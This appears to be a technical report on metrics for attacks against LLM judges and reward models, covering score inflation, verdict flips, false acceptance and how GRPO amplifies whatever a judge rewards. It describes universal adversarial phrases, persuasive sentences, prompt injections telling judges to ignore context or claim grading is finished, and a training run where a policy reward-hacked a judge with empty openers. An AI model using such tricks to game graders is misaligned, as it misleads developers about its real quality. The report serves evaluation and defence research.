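# Attack-success metrics for LLM judges and reward models

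## What is an attack on an LLM judge, and when does it count as a success?

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades answers, usually those of other language models. Developers use LLM judges because human grading is slow and expensive, and because judges often agree with people more than 80% of the time, according to *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The grades are used to rank finished models in benchmarks and as the reward in training, the signal that determines which kinds of answer a model will write more often.

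An attack on a judge is anything in an answer that gets the answer a better grade than it deserves. It can be a passage that a program has optimised against one particular judge, or something as simple as a single colon, which Zhao and colleagues found that some judges accept as the correct answer to a reasoning problem. Deciding what grade an answer deserves requires a standard other than the judge itself, and studies differ in which standard they use and how large an undeserved gain they count as a success.

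### Forms of grading

Suppose a problem asks for the sum of the first twenty odd numbers, which is 400. A model writes a few lines of work, gets 380, and ends with a sentence assuring the reader that the solution is complete and certain. The attack is that final sentence, which contains no mathematics.

In pointwise grading, a judge gives a single answer a numerical score without comparing it to other answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a typical prompt, which instructs the judge to write out its reasoning and then rate the answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity.

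In pairwise grading, the judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. The AlpacaEval leaderboard has a judge compare each model's answers with those of a reference model, and ranks the models by their share of wins. The order of the answers can affect the judge's choice, so careful evaluators run every comparison twice, once in each order.

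When a trusted solution exists, the judge can compare the answer with it and accept or reject the answer. Zhao and colleagues write such a judge as a function J(q, a\*, o) → {YES, NO}, where q is the question, a\* the reference solution and o the model's output. In training, a YES becomes a reward of 1 and a NO becomes 0. Such a grader is a verifier, and it need not be a language model, since a short program can compare a final number with an answer key. But programs make mistakes too. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, that a checker that compares strings can reject "0.5" because the key has "1/2". A judge handles such variations better, but the same tolerance makes it vulnerable to the sentence at the end of the 380 answer.

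An attack that fails against a judge under one form of grading may succeed under another, because the forms can disagree even on honest answers. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) note in *LLMs-as-Judges* that a judge may score one answer 5 and another 4, yet not prefer the first when it compares the two side by side. It may also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C.

### Reward models and prompted judges

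Many training pipelines use a reward model instead of a judge. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard method. Developers add a small output layer to a language model so that it produces one number, then train it on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. If r₁ and r₂ are the model's numbers for the two answers, the model's predicted probability that a person prefers answer 1 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training raises this probability for the answers that people chose.

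The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score would not change the result. A two-point rise on one reward model therefore has no fixed meaning and can't be compared with a two-point rise on another. When a judge scores on a ten-point scale, its written instructions at least give the same rise some meaning.

Unlike a standard reward model, a prompted judge is an ordinary language model that follows instructions and writes out its verdict, often with reasons. Its developers can change its standards by editing the prompt, whereas a standard reward model needs new training. Some researchers train a language model to write verdicts and call the result a "generative reward model", but in this report it counts as a judge.

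Training can also use pairwise verdicts, but the training algorithm needs a number for each answer. In the usual conversion, which Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *RRC*, the judge compares the new answer with a reference answer from the same model, and the reward is the probability that the judge names the new one as better. Their own method compares several answers to the same prompt with each other and counts each answer's wins. With either method, an attack that makes an answer win more comparisons also raises its reward.

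### Two kinds of attacker

A person may game a judge on purpose. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who submits content for grading, such as an exam answer, a piece of code or a benchmark entry. The attacker can write anything in the submission, including instructions to the judge, but cannot change the judge's prompt or parameters or see the competing answers. Yang, Hooi and colleagues (*Turning Bias into Bugs*, 2026) built a subtler attacker of this kind, whose targets include leaderboards. Their program chooses from eight kinds of stylistic edit, sends the edited answer to the judge, reads the score, and gradually learns which edits raise that judge's scores. It is limited to 25 interactions. The edits are meant to preserve the content, and the original answers are already good, so a higher score is unlikely to reflect a real improvement.

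The other attacker is a policy, which is the model in training. It can exploit a judge without any plan to cheat, because training makes whatever earns reward more frequent, even an empty phrase. Zhao and colleagues discovered their flaw this way, without anyone designing an attack. They were training a model with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open language model, as the judge, and the run collapsed. The answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) and consisted of openers such as "Solution", which the judge kept accepting. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports something similar in preliminary experiments, and adds rules to its judge prompts against prompt injection, which is text in an answer that poses as an instruction to the judge.

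A person can submit a string that no model would write on its own, whereas a policy can exploit only patterns it already produces occasionally, because training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge rewards it (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026, *Which Loopholes Get Found?*). But the policy gets far more attempts. Each training run in that study submitted 76,800 answers to the judge, compared with the stylistic attacker's 25 interactions. A list of strings that fool a judge is therefore good evidence of what a person could do to it, but much weaker evidence of what a policy will do.

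### How a reward becomes a habit

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training method, shows how little it takes. For each prompt the policy writes a group of G answers, often eight, and the grader gives each one a reward r. The method then measures each answer against its own group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

The result, A, is the answer's advantage. The numerator is the answer's reward minus the group's mean reward, and the denominator is the spread of rewards in the group. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

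If the judge accepts only one of eight answers to a hard problem, that answer gets an advantage of about 2.5, and each of the others gets about −0.35. On an easier problem where the judge accepts six of eight, each accepted answer gets only about 0.54. When all eight receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. So if the 380 answer is the only one in its group that the judge accepts, training reinforces it strongly. The formula doesn't take into account whether an answer is right, and Gupta and Joshi conclude that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers.

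Best-of-N selection draws N answers from a model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without further training. A larger N is more likely to include a strong answer, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) warns that it can also make it easier to find an answer that wins only because of the reward model's errors.

### The attack success rate

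An attack success rate is the number of attempts that met the success criterion divided by the number of attempts counted. The term is common in red teaming, where testers try to provoke undesirable behaviour from a model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that researchers often compare these rates when the comparison means little. They liken this to calling a new treatment better because its two-year survival rate is higher than the old treatment's three-year survival rate.

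The choice of success criterion alone can greatly change the reported success rate. Yang and colleagues count a success whenever the edited answer scores strictly higher than the original. By that rule, the empty sentence succeeds if it raises the 380 answer from 3 to 4 out of 10, even though that change might not affect any decision. Li and colleagues are stricter about single scores, and require the rise in the judge's score to exceed any rise in a separate measure of the answer's quality. For comparisons, they count a success each time the judge fails to choose the better reference answer, over both orders. In translation tasks, their strongest attack, which combines several kinds of inserted text, reached 94.55% on single scores and 51.06% on comparisons. Either figure could accurately be called "the attack success rate", but it would tell readers little without the criterion behind it.

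Reviews of the field have the same problem. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) tabulates nine studies of attacks, but readers can't rank the attacks from the results column because it mixes success rates, multiples of the original score, false-positive rates and drops in the detection of unsafe text.

Studies of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, show how much a success rate can depend on its denominator. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that the rate is usually the share of requests that succeed, and that a request counts as a success if any one of several responses passes. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 90 independent attempts raise the chance of at least one success to about 60%, even though the attack is no more effective per attempt.

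The same study shows why a report of attack success must state who or what judged it. The researchers translated requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and measured a success rate of 96.0% with a keyword test that counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. A language model that applied written criteria for harmful content put the rate at 2.7%. When Nguyen and colleagues read the responses selected for one of the three target models, they found that 31 of 50 merely translated the request back into English. They still do not treat the lower figure as the truth, because disagreement between two automatic graders cannot by itself show which one is wrong. Finding out requires a reference label, which is a trusted verdict on each response from an independent source.

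*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) suggests checking the grader against human labels on part of the data, then multiplying the reported success rate by the grader's precision, the share of its "success" verdicts that the human labels confirm. This corrects for false successes but not for real successes that the grader missed.

An outside label is even more necessary when the judge is the target, because the judge's own verdict cannot show that it was fooled. Li and colleagues had a model write deliberately poor answers and then verified the defects by hand. Lyu and colleagues used a program that compares the final number in an answer with the answer key, hid its verdicts from the policy, and checked it against a blind human audit. The program and the audit agreed on 195 of 200 responses. In the other five, the answer was correct but the policy had not put it in the expected format.

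Even an exact check depends on how its designer defines "correct." Gupta and Joshi observe that an answer that reaches the right number through faulty steps is correct if the designer cares only about final answers, but accepting it is an error if the designer wants valid reasoning.

### Right and wrong, accepted and rejected

Given a reference label, each accept-or-reject verdict falls into one of four cells. The counts below are for an invented batch of 100 answers.

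| Reference label | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right (60) | Correct acceptance: 57 | False rejection: 3 |
| Answer is wrong (40) | False acceptance: 10 | Correct rejection: 30 |

The ten false acceptances are 25% of the wrong answers, 10% of all answers and about 15% of the accepted ones, while the judge's accuracy over the whole batch is 87%. The 25% is the false-acceptance rate, which most papers call the false-positive rate. The 10% is the exploitation rate, the share of a policy's outputs that are wrong and that the judge accepts. This rate depends on the policy as well as the judge. If the policy writes more wrong answers of the same kind, the exploitation rate rises while the false-acceptance rate stays the same.

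The 380 answer and its confident closing sentence can now illustrate all five measures:

- Score inflation is the rise in a judge's score that the empty sentence causes, for example from 3 to 6 out of 10.
- The verdict flip rate is the share of two-answer comparisons in which an attack changes the winner to the attacked answer, as when the 380 answer loses to a rival without the sentence and beats it with the sentence.
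- Swap consistency is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the same answer after the two change places, so a judge that prefers the 380 answer only when it comes first brings the figure down.
- The false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts as correct, and the 380 answer adds to it if the judge says yes with the reference solution of 400 in front of it.
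- The cross-judge transfer rate is the share of attacks successful on one judge that also succeed on another, which here means trying the same sentence on a second judge once it has worked on the first.

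## How far can an attack raise a score?

The rise in the 380 answer's score from 3 to 6 out of 10 is the inflation of one answer, but a study tests many answers and has to summarize their score changes in one number. Researchers do this in four main ways, which can lead to different conclusions about which attack is stronger or which judge is weaker.

### Four versions of score inflation

The mean rise is the simplest version. If sᵢ is the judge's score for answer i without the attack and sᵢ′ is its score with the attack, then over n answers

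$$\text{mean rise} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i' - s_i)$$

*AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) reports how the judge LMUnit-70B scored answers from RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be worse. Inserting adversarial strings raised the worse answers' average score by 1.48 points, from 2.68 to 4.16 out of 5.

A mean rise of 1.5 points could come from every answer gaining 1.5 points, or from half the answers gaining three and the rest not changing. Falls also cancel rises in the mean. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested systems that review scientific papers, using papers with manipulative text added. The study's own system had the smallest mean change, but its changes had standard deviations of 2.46 and 1.85 points under two ways of scoring, so some papers' scores changed a lot. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) avoids the cancelling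 by using the absolute size of each change, but this makes an attack that lowers scores look as strong as one that raises them by the same amount.

Dividing the mean rise by the standard deviation of the clean scores removes the units. The clean scores in *AdvJudge-Zero* have a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the attack raised scores by about 1.06 standard deviations. The result depends on the answers tested, because a mixture of excellent and terrible answers has a wide spread, which makes the same attack look smaller, while a narrow spread makes it look larger. The raw rise can mislead when the spread is narrow. One system's scores in *Beyond Imitation* hardly moved under attack, probably because it gave nearly every paper a score between 4 and 6 anyway.

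A rise in score can also be compared with the changes that harmless edits cause. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) measured these changes for two process reward models, which score the steps of a solution. Rephrasing changed the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM by −0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.03. For Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, the average was −0.02 and the standard deviation was 0.05. A rise of 0.1 would therefore be well outside the usual variation from rephrasing on the Qwen model, and less clearly outside it on the Skywork model.

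To measure the gain in rank, researchers attack one answer at a time, leave the other answers to the same question unchanged, and record the attacked answer's rank. With N answers, an attack that does nothing leaves the average rank at (N + 1)/2, and a perfect attack brings it to 1. Ranks work for any grader, whatever its units. But an answer ranks first whether it leads by a hundredth of a point or by three points, and when the clean scores are close together, a tiny increase can move an answer past all the others.

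The last version is the share of answers that reach the top score, or some high threshold, under attack minus the share that reach it without the attack. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, the share scoring 4 or more rose from 37.7% to 80.9%, a gain of 43.2 percentage points. Reporting only the 80.9% would credit the attack with bad answers that already had high scores.

A threshold also misses score changes that don't cross it, so it can rank judges differently from the mean. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told language models to rewrite 120 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR so that they presented the same science more favourably. After rewrites by Claude Opus 4.8, the mean rating rose by 0.46 points with Qwen 3.5 Flash as the judge and by only 0.09 with GPT-5.5. But the share of papers rated 6 or higher, which the rubric treats as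 acceptable, rose by 5.8 percentage points with Qwen and by 10.8 with GPT-5.5. The threshold would matter more to an author who wants a paper accepted.

### Phrases that work on any answer

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) began the study of these attacks with *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*. They looked for universal phrases, which are short strings of words that raise the score of any text they follow. They used a program to search for the phrases on FlanT5-xl, a small model with 3 billion parameters, then tested them on new material. The two datasets were TopicalChat, which has six replies to each conversation, and SummEval, which has sixteen summaries of each news article.

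They measured success by average rank so that they could compare single scores, from 1 to 5, with pairwise comparisons, which gave a probability that one answer is better. The results below are for four-word phrases on FlanT5-xl itself.

| Quality judged | Form of grading | Clean | Attacked | Average rank, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopicalChat, overall | Single score | 2.93 | 4.63 | 3.50 → 1.07 |
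| TopicalChat, overall | Comparison | 50% | 53.94% | 3.50 → 3.16 |
| SummEval, overall | Single score | 3.73 | 4.74 | 8.50 → 1.03 |
| SummEval, overall | Comparison | 50% | 51.34% | 8.50 → 7.96 |
| SummEval, consistency | Single score | 3.88 | 4.35 | 8.50 → 1.71 |

The rises of 1.70 points and 3.94 percentage points are in different units, but their effects on rank can be compared. The phrase moved almost any reply to first place under single scoring and barely changed its rank in comparisons. In the last row, a rise of only 0.47 points moved the average summary from the middle of sixteen to nearly the top, because the clean averages for the sixteen sources of summaries all lay between 3.61 and 4.00.

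Raina and colleagues suggest that comparisons are harder to attack because the phrase has to work whatever the other answer is. They also ran every comparison in both orders, so the same phrase must make the judge more likely to name answer A when the attacked answer comes first and less likely when it comes second. To test whether these opposite demands explain the gap, they fixed the attacked answer in one position and searched for new phrases. Those phrases did only slightly better, if at all, so the opposite demands explain little of the gap. The researchers don't settle what explains the rest.

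They also tried the phrases, unchanged, on Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5. On TopicalChat the phrases worked on nearly every judge, especially when the judge graded how well a reply continued the conversation. They were less effective when the more powerful models graded overall quality. Results on SummEval were mixed. The four-word phrase for overall quality raised Llama2's average from 3.74 to 4.44, but lowered Mistral's from 1.92 to 1.83 and GPT-3.5's from 3.76 to 3.52. Shorter phrases tended to work better on GPT-3.5, possibly because the longer ones were fitted too closely to FlanT5-xl.

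All four judges were superseded long ago, and FlanT5-xl was a poor judge even of clean text. Its single scores for overall quality on TopicalChat had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with human ratings. The rise from 2.93 to 4.63 is therefore weak evidence of how far an attack could raise a current judge's scores.

### Persuasion and rewriting

*Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used ordinary persuasive sentences instead of optimised phrases. GPT-4o wrote solutions with deliberate errors to problems from six maths benchmarks, and people reviewed them. The researchers then added seven kinds of sentence, such as praise for the grader, claims that most people agree with the solution, or appeals to be consistent with past grading. Fourteen judges scored the solutions from 0 to 5. The added sentences don't correct any errors, so they shouldn't raise the scores.

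"Can You Trick the Grader?" reports that persuasive language inflates LLM judges' scores by up to 8% on average. That figure matches the result for GPT-3.5-turbo on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, where an appeal to consistency raised the mean score from 3.88 to 4.19. This is a rise of 0.31 points, or 8% of the score without the attack. The same rise in points is a larger percentage when the original score is lower. On one benchmark, combining two kinds of persuasion raised the score from another judge, Qwen 2.5 14B, from 3.02 to 3.34, an increase of 10.6% but only 0.32 points.

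Some of the study's averages, including the 3.55% average effect for the appeal to consistency, count only the cases in which the score rose. The mean score GPT-4o gave fell more often than it rose, with rises in 14 of the 42 combinations of seven kinds of sentence and six benchmarks. It fell on all six benchmarks when the sentence claimed that most people agree. Hwang and colleagues conclude that every judge they tested is vulnerable, which holds for an attacker who can try several sentences and keep the best. With GPT-4o, an attacker who picked a sentence at random would usually have lowered the score.

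The evidence on 2026 judges comes mostly from AI peer review. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite 60 ICLR papers, giving them an AI review of each. The rewrites raised the scores from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by an average of 0.45 points on a 1-to-10 scale and cost about 25 cents per paper. In the study by Li, Wang and colleagues, the effect depended heavily on which model did the rewriting. Papers that Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote for all six of the study's rhetorical aims gained an average of 0.38 points across five judges and two grading prompts, while those rewritten by GPT-5.5 gained 0.03. Under the standard prompt, GPT-5.5's rewrites lowered the mean rating from Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.14.

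Newer judges still respond to presentation, but a plain rewrite changes their scores by less than half a point out of ten on average. Optimised attacks can have a much larger effect. According to Al Masoud and colleagues' account of the RobustJudge tests, one such attack raised a commercial judge's average subscores from about 1.5 to over 6.0.

### Ceilings and units

Suppose an attack makes a judge give 10 out of 10 to anything. It raises an answer with a clean score of 9 by 1 point and an answer with a clean score of 3 by 7. A team that tests the attack on answers that score 9 will therefore report a seventh of the inflation reported by a team that tests it on answers that score 3. If success requires the score to change by at least 2 points, as in Maloyan and Namiot's criterion, no attack can succeed by raising a score of 9.

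One remedy is to divide the mean rise by the gap between the clean mean and the maximum score. For the attack that always yields a 10, the result is 100% for both teams. The attack in *AdvJudge-Zero* raised the mean by 1.48 of a possible 2.32 points, or 64%. The ratio becomes unstable when the clean mean is near the maximum, because a rise of a single point can then count as 100%. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) instead counts only papers with a clean score below 8 and reports how many of them rise. The result still depends heavily on the choice of papers. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, inserted instructions raised the scores of 96.43% of such papers from NeurIPS 2022 but only 25.84% of those from ICLR 2025.

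Some judges give scores near the maximum even without an attack. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) had several models score solutions to research-level maths problems from 1 to 10. Qwen3-235B gave most solutions scores near 10, whereas the GPT-OSS judges used much of the scale. An attack would therefore produce little score inflation on the Qwen judge, however easy it was to fool. A judge that already gives full marks to every wrong answer has a score inflation of zero.

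The starting score can also mislead because ratings vary from one run to the next. A paper selected for an unusually low first rating will tend to get a higher one next time, with or without an attack. In the study by Li, Wang and colleagues, papers that a judge first rated between 1 and 3 gained 1.05 points on average after rewrites that emphasised the evidence, while those first rated between 8 and 10 lost 0.19. The ceiling on scores probably explains part of this difference. Chance probably explains part of it too, since low ratings also tended to rise after rewrites meant to make the paper sound weaker.

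Converting every score to a percentage of its scale doesn't make studies comparable either. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers by the same criteria and changed only the range of numbers it could use. After conversion to a 0-to-100 scale, 14.2% of the scores differed by more than 10 points from those originally given on the 0-to-5 scale. On one benchmark of difficult prompts, the mean converted score was 97.4 on the 0-to-5 scale and 93.3 on the 0-to-10 scale. The 0.31-point rise in the persuasion study would be about 6 points after the same conversion, not much more than this 4.1-point difference.

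Reward models have no fixed scale, so the size of a raw rise in points depends on the scale each model uses. Suppose a model gives a good answer 1.5 and a bad answer 1.2, and an attack lifts the bad answer to 1.7. The inflation is 0.5. If the developers multiply every score by ten, the scores become 15, 12 and 17, and the inflation becomes 5. The attack is no stronger, since the bad answer still overtakes the good one as it did before. The rise in standard deviations is also unchanged, because the spread of scores grows tenfold too.

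### What remains of the rise in training

GRPO removes the scale of the rewards when it divides by the group's standard deviation, so multiplying every reward by ten has no effect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an answer gains only by scoring higher than the other answers to the same prompt.

For example, a group of four answers might contain one wrong answer with a clean reward of 3 and three others with clean rewards of 5, 6 and 6. An attack could then raise the wrong answer's reward by different amounts.

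| Reward of the wrong answer | Its advantage | Advantage of the 5 | Advantage of each 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (clean) | −1.41 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| 4 | −1.31 | −0.26 | 0.78 |
| 7 | 1.22 | −1.22 | 0.00 |
| 103 | 1.50 | −0.51 | −0.49 |

The rise from 3 to 4 achieves almost nothing, because the wrong answer is still last and training still makes it less likely. At 7 it has overtaken the others, and training makes it more likely. Strictly, it needs only to pass the group's mean. A further 96 points then add just 0.28 to its advantage. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, prove that the advantage can never exceed √(G − 1) in a group of G answers. (The limit is slightly lower, (G − 1)/√G, with the form of standard deviation used in the table, which makes it 1.5 for four answers.)

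Their proof also shows that as one reward grows without limit, the differences between the other answers' advantages shrink to zero. Extreme inflation therefore does its additional damage by weakening what the policy learns from comparing the honestly scored answers. In the bottom row, the answers with rewards of 5 and 6 get almost the same negative advantage, so the policy learns almost nothing about which is better.

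The advantage from an attack also disappears once every answer in the group contains it. If the same phrase adds four points to every answer, the mean rises by four and the advantages don't change. The judge's scores remain inflated, but training no longer makes the phrase more or less likely.

The level of a score does matter when developers select answers across prompts, for example to keep the best 30% of a large collection as training data. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) subtracted a different constant from the scores for each prompt, based on how the reward model scored other answers to that prompt. This left the ranking within every prompt unchanged, but across six reward models it changed 23% to 50% of the selected answers and lowered the average human rating of the selection by 0.07 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 4. They weren't studying attacks, but for the same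 reason, an attack that inflates an answer's score can get that answer into the training data even if it doesn't overtake any other answer to the same prompt.

### When the answer really is better

It is much harder to show that a rewritten scientific paper is no better than the original than to show that an empty sentence does not improve the 380 answer, because the rewrite may make the argument clearer. Baumann and colleagues therefore examined what the rewrites changed. They found more hedging words and more words of emphasis, and most of the more substantial edits were interpretations that the experiments did not support. They also note that no rewrite added an experiment. This is good evidence that the science did not improve, but human readers may still find some of the rewritten papers clearer. If they do, and the rubric rewards clarity, part of the 0.45 points is deserved.

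Li, Wang and colleagues separate framing from polish better by rewriting each paper in opposite directions, for instance with bolder and with more cautious claims of novelty, so that both versions have been through a rewriter. The bolder versions scored higher overall, and the gap was wider in the ratings for soundness and contribution than in the rating for presentation, although the experiments were supposed to be the same. A clearer paper might deserve a better presentation score, but it is hard to see why bolder wording should make the same experiment sounder. The comparison still relies on the rewriters having kept the content intact. The researchers asked for this in the prompt but checked it automatically only for elements such as citations, equations and code.

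In maths, it is easier to attribute a score rise to the attack, because researchers can add the attack to an answer with a known error and leave the error in place, as Hwang and colleagues did. For open-ended answers, researchers can instead use a quality-adjusted score difference, which subtracts any real improvement in the answer from the rise in the judge's score. Training provides no fixed pair of versions to compare. A policy that starts to show its working may earn more reward because the working helps it reach the right answer, or because the judge gives credit for anything that looks like working, and researchers can't tell which from the reward alone.

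## How often does an attack change which answer wins?

If an attack raises the 380 answer's score from 3 to 6 out of 10, the answer still loses to a correct answer that scores 9. The verdict flip rate counts only comparisons that the attacked answer loses without the attack and wins with it, however much its score rises. This suits leaderboards that rank models by wins, and it avoids comparing points on different scales. But the rate depends heavily on which comparisons go into the denominator, and researchers have made several choices.

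### One hundred comparisons

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers. A reference label marks one answer in each pair as worse, and the attacker modifies that answer. The counts below are invented.

| | Worse answer wins with the attack | Better answer wins with the attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer wins without the attack | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Worse answer wins without the attack | 18 | 2 | 20 |
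| Total | 42 | 58 | 100 |

The attack flips 24 of the 100 verdicts (24%) to the worse answer. But the worse answer was already winning 20 of the comparisons, so only the other 80 could be flipped, and the flip rate among those is 30%. An evaluator who never runs the comparisons without the attack sees only the 42 wins and reports 42%, although the worse answer would have won 18 of those anyway. The win rate rises by 22 percentage points, from 20% to 42%. The rise is less than 24 points because the attack made the worse answer lose two comparisons it would otherwise have won.

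Suppose the evaluator repeats every comparison with the answers in the opposite order. The judge gets the same 80 right without the attack, and this time the attack flips 16 verdicts, 10 of them in pairs that it also flipped in the first order. Across both orders, the attack flips 40 of 200 verdicts, or 20%. But 10% of pairs flip in both orders, and 30% flip in at least one. A flip in only one order may be partly due to the judge's preference for answers in a particular position.

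So the same judge and attack can yield figures from 10% to 42%. The 30% figure best measures the attack's power over the judge, because it leaves out comparisons that could not flip. A judge that prefers the worse answer in 95 of 100 pairs can't have a flip rate above 5% over all comparisons, however easily an attack fools it. But the 30% figure doesn't show how often the judge was wrong before the attack, so readers also need the number of clean losses, which is 20 here.

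Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot (2025), in *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks*, divide flips by all attempts. They tested two small judges, Qwen2.5-3B and Falcon3-3B, on pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions. Their strongest attack, an optimised string added to the end of one answer, flipped 31.2% and 32.4% of verdicts. Random text of the same length flipped only 1.2% and 1.5%, so the extra length alone can't explain the result. They describe the attacked answer as the one that was initially losing "or the target for manipulation", so some attacked answers may already have been winning. If half of them were, 31.2% of all attempts would be 62.4% of the attempts that could succeed. They also attacked only the second answer in each pair and did not test the opposite order.

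*Style Over Substance* (2026) tests judges that decide whether a reply is safe by adding commentary to the reply. It counts flips only among verdicts that were correct before the commentary was added. Commentary that changed only the tone flipped 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts. Some flips made a judge stricter, so an attacker would not want all of them.

### Winning against a fixed opponent

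On a leaderboard such as AlpacaEval, where every model faces the same opponent, a model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, or the average probability the judge assigns to its answer being better. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses 805 instructions. In its standard version in 2024, GPT-4-1106-preview was both the opponent and the judge.

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tested a "null model", which gives the same reply to every instruction. Replies that only praised themselves or asked to win had win rates below 1%. The researchers then wrote a reply that imitated the layout of the judge's prompt to confuse the judge about where the real answers were. After an automatic search improved its opening, this reply had a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model at the time.

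The length-controlled win rate is adjusted to remove the advantage of long answers. The null model's reply was short, so the adjustment raised its win rate by almost ten percentage points from the raw 76.9%, even though the reply had no useful content. Measured by outright verdicts, the null model won 84.0% of comparisons.

The 86.5% win rate doesn't show what a null model would achieve today, because the judge is long out of date and the attack exploited the layout of one prompt. But the experiment has an unusually clear baseline. A reply that ignores the question deserves no wins, so almost all of the win rate measures the judge's failure. With an ordinary model, a 60% win rate includes deserved wins, and an evaluator needs the same model's results without the attack to separate those from the wins the attack caused.

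### Fifteen attacks in both forms of grading

Li and colleagues built RobustJudge, a testing framework that runs the same kinds of attack on single scores and on comparisons. It includes 15 attacks, eight of which need no search. Five of the eight each use a different kind of text: a request for a high score, escape characters, an instruction to ignore the context, a false claim that the grading is finished, or false reasoning in the answer's favour. A sixth combines such texts, a seventh deletes the answer, and the eighth adds a long, meaningless suffix. The other seven attacks search for effective text using the judge's replies, its output probabilities or a model's internals.

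Each poor answer has a better reference answer as its rival, and the framework has four measures. Let sᵢ and sᵢ′ be the judge's scores out of 10 for answer i without and with the attack, and let qᵢ and qᵢ′ be separate quality scores between 0 and 1. The score difference is the mean rise from the previous section, divided by ten. The quality-adjusted score difference also subtracts any change in the quality score. For one answer it is

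$$d_i = 0.1\,(s_i' - s_i) - (q_i' - q_i)$$

and the study reports the average over all N answers. For translations, the quality score comes from BLEURT, a model trained on human ratings that compares a text with the reference. If an attack raises the judge's score from 2 to 4 while the quality score rises from 0.40 to 0.45, the adjusted difference is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. For maths, logic and general knowledge, the researchers set the quality score to zero, so they make no adjustment.

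Written as formulas, the two success rates described earlier are

$$\text{pointwise success} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[d_i > 0]$$

$$\text{pairwise success} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{1}[v_i^{AB} \neq \text{ref}] + \mathbf{1}[v_i^{BA} \neq \text{ref}]\right)$$

Here **1**[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, "ref" is the reference answer, and the two v's are the judge's verdicts in the two orders.

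The 2025 version of the study gives results for five judges on 30 translation items, and the pointwise and pairwise success rates differ greatly. Averaged over the 15 attacks, Llama-3.3-70B has a pointwise rate of 60.89% and a pairwise rate of 4.22%. Which judge looks weakest also depends on the measure. Qwen-2.5 has the highest pointwise rate, at 72.44%, but its pairwise rate is 17.78%, and Mistral-7B has the highest pairwise rate.

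The measures also rank the attacks differently, as a selection of the results for Qwen-2.5 shows.

| Attack on Qwen-2.5 | Mean rise, points out of 10 | Pointwise success | Pairwise success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined instructions | 5.56 | 100% | 60.00% |
| Telling the judge to ignore its context | 3.42 | 86.67% | 43.33% |
| PAIR, a search guided by the judge's replies | 6.97 | 100% | 25.00% |
| Pretending that grading is finished | 0.18 | 36.67% | 21.67% |
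| Deleting the answer ("Empty") | 4.47 | 100% | 3.33% |
| Long suffix | 5.91 | 86.67% | 1.67% |

Deleting the answer succeeds 63 percentage points more often than pretending that grading is finished when the judge scores a single answer, but 18 points less often when the judge compares two answers. Across all 15 attacks on this judge, the rank correlation between the two success rates is only about 0.4. Combined instructions do best on both measures. But a developer who used success on single scores to decide which other attacks to defend against would put deletion near the top, even though it hardly ever wins a comparison.

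### What counted as a success

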